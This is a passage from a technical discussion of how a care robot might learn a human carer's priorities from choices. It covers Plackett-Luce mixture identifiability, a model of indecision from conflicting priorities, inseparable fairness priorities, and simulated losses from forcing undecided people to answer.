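Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairwise choices do not identify a mixture of two Plackett-Luce components, however many items there are. Their theorem also implies that, with only three items, even complete orderings do not always identify the mixture. A two-component mixture over three norms has five free parameters, and the six possible orderings have only five free probabilities, so the carer's three norms are too few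 to support the model without further assumptions.

With four or more items, each of the following identifies a two-component mixture:

- the top three items, in order, on each occasion
- the top two items in order, together with pairwise choices
- the single item chosen from every set of two, three or four
- complete orderings of every set of four

The third kind of data works because choices from sets of different sizes reveal second places. Call the items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Someone who would pick $b$ from the set of $b$, $c$ and $d$ must rank it either first of all four or second after $a$. Hence

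$$P(a\text{ first},\,b\text{ second})=P(b\text{ from }\{b,c,d\})-P(b\text{ from }\{a,b,c,d\}).$$

To use this, a robot would need to see situations in which the carer can keep only one of three or four norms. Such situations are probably rare in a home, so the robot could instead describe them to him and ask which norm he would keep.

To fit the mixture, Zhao and Xia adjust the parameters until the predicted probabilities of selected events match their observed shares. On large datasets, this method was much faster and more accurate than an earlier general-purpose algorithm. It isn't known whether any data of this kind always identify three or more components. Zhao and Xia's theory treats occasions as independent draws, but a carer's outlook might last for several days. That would help the robot, since it could pool those days to learn one ordering at a time.

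### Conflict as a state of its own

In a mixture, the carer always has a definite ordering. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who holds several authoritative priorities at once and may be unable to settle a conflict between them. They draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's account of value pluralism, in which people reason from several core values and find a decision hard when those values conflict.

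In their model a priority ranks whole *decision rules*, where a rule specifies what to do in every possible case. Each priority $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights sum to one. For a choice between two options in one case, let $\Delta_j$ be how much better the first option is according to priority $j$, negative if it is worse. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

$$s^{+}=\sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0}\omega_j\Delta_j,\qquad s^{-}=\sum_{j:\,\Delta_j<0}\omega_j|\Delta_j|.$$

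The *valence*, $s^{+}+s^{-}$, measures how much is at stake, and the *decisiveness*, $s^{+}-s^{-}$, measures how far the evidence favours one side. If the valence is below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If the valence is above $\tau_r$ but the absolute value of the decisiveness is less than a fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of the valence, the person is in conflict. Otherwise one option wins.

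Weights of 0.50 for S, 0.31 for P and 0.19 for T, with a β of 7, give rates of 79 per cent for S over P, 70 per cent for P over T and 90 per cent for S over T, close to the carer's record. When the patient stands up in the bathroom, the evidence is 0.50 for going in and 0.31 for staying out, a difference of 0.19. On another occasion, there is a mild risk to her safety, worth 0.19, and no reason to stay away. The difference is the same, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that he helps her 79 per cent of the time in both cases.

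Flanigan and Si's model separates the two cases when $\tau_\kappa$ is 0.25 and $\tau_r$ is below 0.19. If he were allowed to say that he is torn, he would do so 46 per cent of the time at the bathroom door and 11 per cent of the time in the mild case. His reversals would reflect two strong reasons in near balance at the door and low stakes in the mild case.

Flanigan and Si prove that, under two restrictions, their model reduces to exactly the models with one score per option, including Bradley-Terry. First, both thresholds must be zero, so that the person always favours one side and the model treats any hesitation as noise between two definite answers. Second, each priority's verdict on a case must not depend on what the rule does in other cases.

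Earlier models also allowed for indecision. Extensions of Bradley-Terry that allow ties date from the 1960s, and one has the same form as a single level of LORI. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) proposes several reasons why a person might decline to choose. In some of its models, indecision depends on how desirable each option is, and in others on how little the options differ. Flanigan and Si derive indecision from conflicting priorities, which explains why choosing between two options of similar value may feel easy in one case and agonising in another.

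*Indecision Modeling* also tested whether indecision is just random choice. One group of 62 people answered 15 kidney-allocation questions with the option of flipping a coin, and another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The results contradicted the assumption that a vote for the coin equals half a vote for each patient. Treating a carer's undecided cases as coin tosses would therefore misrepresent what he does when he has to choose.

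Flanigan and Si add evidence from interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney allocations each. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 participants, eight of whom showed them on at least two of the three questions. Their list of signs includes hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so these counts probably overstate how often people were torn.

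A robot might also consult a language model as a stand-in for the carer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models chose a coin flip far less often than people did when it was offered as an option, so such a stand-in would hide the cases in which the carer is torn.

### Priorities that no single case reveals

The other restriction fails for priorities about patterns of choice. Suppose the carer has two patients who often ring for him at the same time, and he wants each to come first about half the time. He can't say which patient he should go to on a given occasion without knowing what happens on the other occasions. His choices split evenly, so Bradley-Terry gives the two patients equal scores. A robot that interpreted equal scores as indifference could always go to the same patient first, which is the outcome he most wants to avoid.

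Flanigan and Si call such priorities *inseparable*. In their smallest example, a rule assigns each of two goods to person $a$ or person $b$, and an egalitarian wants each person to get one. Giving the first good to $a$ is better if the second goes to $b$, and worse by the same amount if the second goes to $a$. If the person judging the cases gives equal weight to all possible rules for the other good, these two effects cancel. The egalitarian priority then has no effect on comparisons of single cases, so no number of them can identify its weight.

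Suppose someone gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping family members a weight of 0.1, and $a$ is a family member. Only the family priority influences the answers, so the learner infers a rule that gives both goods to $a$. That rule scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, while the best rule scores 0.95 and the worst scores 0. A slightly lopsided priority can also mislead the learner. Someone who wants $a$ to receive just over half the goods will lean towards $a$ in every comparison, and the learner will conclude that $a$ should receive everything.

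The proof depends on the person treating every possible rule for the other cases alike. But a real carer usually knows what happened yesterday and takes it into account. Demonstrations also contain information that isolated questions lack, because a carer who wants to be fair to two patients will tend to alternate between them, and the sequence of choices would show this.

### Forced answers and reported indecision

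Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure what a learner loses when undecided people have to answer anyway. Each case offered five candidates for a resource, described by five features with hidden weights. The learner assumed Bradley-Terry, with both thresholds at zero, while the simulated people had thresholds of 0.25. When undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their single most important decisive feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The table gives losses as shares of the utility at stake, averaged over 40 sets of weights. Losses in the first column are measured over typical cases, and those in the second are relative to the largest possible stakes.

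| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The inferred weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, which is more than the average losses suggest. When people fell back on their most important feature, the learner overrated that feature in 38 of 40 runs. Similarly, if the carer settles hard cases by thinking only of safety, a Bradley-Terry learner will overestimate how much weight he gives safety when he isn't torn.

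A second set of simulations let people report that they were undecided. Such a report can say more about the weights than a choice does. With no noise and $\tau_\kappa=0.25$, a carer who is torn between one unit of S and one unit of P must have weights that satisfy

$$|\omega_S-\omega_P|<0.25\,(\omega_S+\omega_P),$$

so S has between 0.6 and 1.67 times the weight of P. A forced choice of S would have revealed only that S weighs more.

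With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a Bradley-Terry learner and 0.34 for a learner that discarded undecided answers. The Bradley-Terry learner did worse even though its simulated people resolved every hard case exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, and the learner could estimate the thresholds along with the weights without learning more slowly. Forced choices that matched the Bradley-Terry assumption worked better only with the highest thresholds, when people were undecided about nearly everything.

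These gains assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might claim to be undecided to save effort, and that the gains may shrink if the learner does not choose its questions carefully. In the skipping experiments, the rate of skipping depended heavily on the instructions, so a threshold estimated under one set of instructions might not apply under another.

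The carer at the bathroom door has to act, but the robot could ask him afterwards whether he had been torn. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to state their priorities in words before interpreting their choices, which could help the learner notice a concern for fairness between patients. They leave the general version of this method to future work.

### The case for simple models

The richer models aren't needed to explain the carer's thirty choices, because Bradley-Terry, with two free parameters, already fits them about as well as any constant probabilities could. Flanigan and Si's model would need five parameters for his three norms: two free weights, β and two thresholds. LORI with one level per norm would need a consistency parameter and a threshold for each, as well as the order of the norms. Ten occasions of each conflict are too few to estimate most of these reliably.

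A richer model could still be true, but it would often barely change what the robot does. In the simulated cancer data with a single reward, LORI predicted no better than T-REX, and where a strict priority existed, the gain was only about three percentage points. Forced answers worsened the performance of Flanigan and Si's Bradley-Terry learner by at most 2.6 per cent on average. There is little reason to fit a more elaborate model for a robot that mostly encounters conflicts it has already observed, at about the same stakes.

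The worst-case losses of 17 to 39 per cent are harder to dismiss, and for a home robot they may matter more than the average. With weights of 3.2 for S and 1 for T, which reproduce the carer's choices at β = 1, four late doses outweigh leaving the patient to stand alone. A robot that minimised the total weight of its violations would therefore leave her. A carer with a strict priority would be appalled, but the thirty choices fit him equally well because each had only one violation on either side. The robot would learn more about whether the carer's priority is strict from one question about several late doses than from another thirty ordinary occasions.
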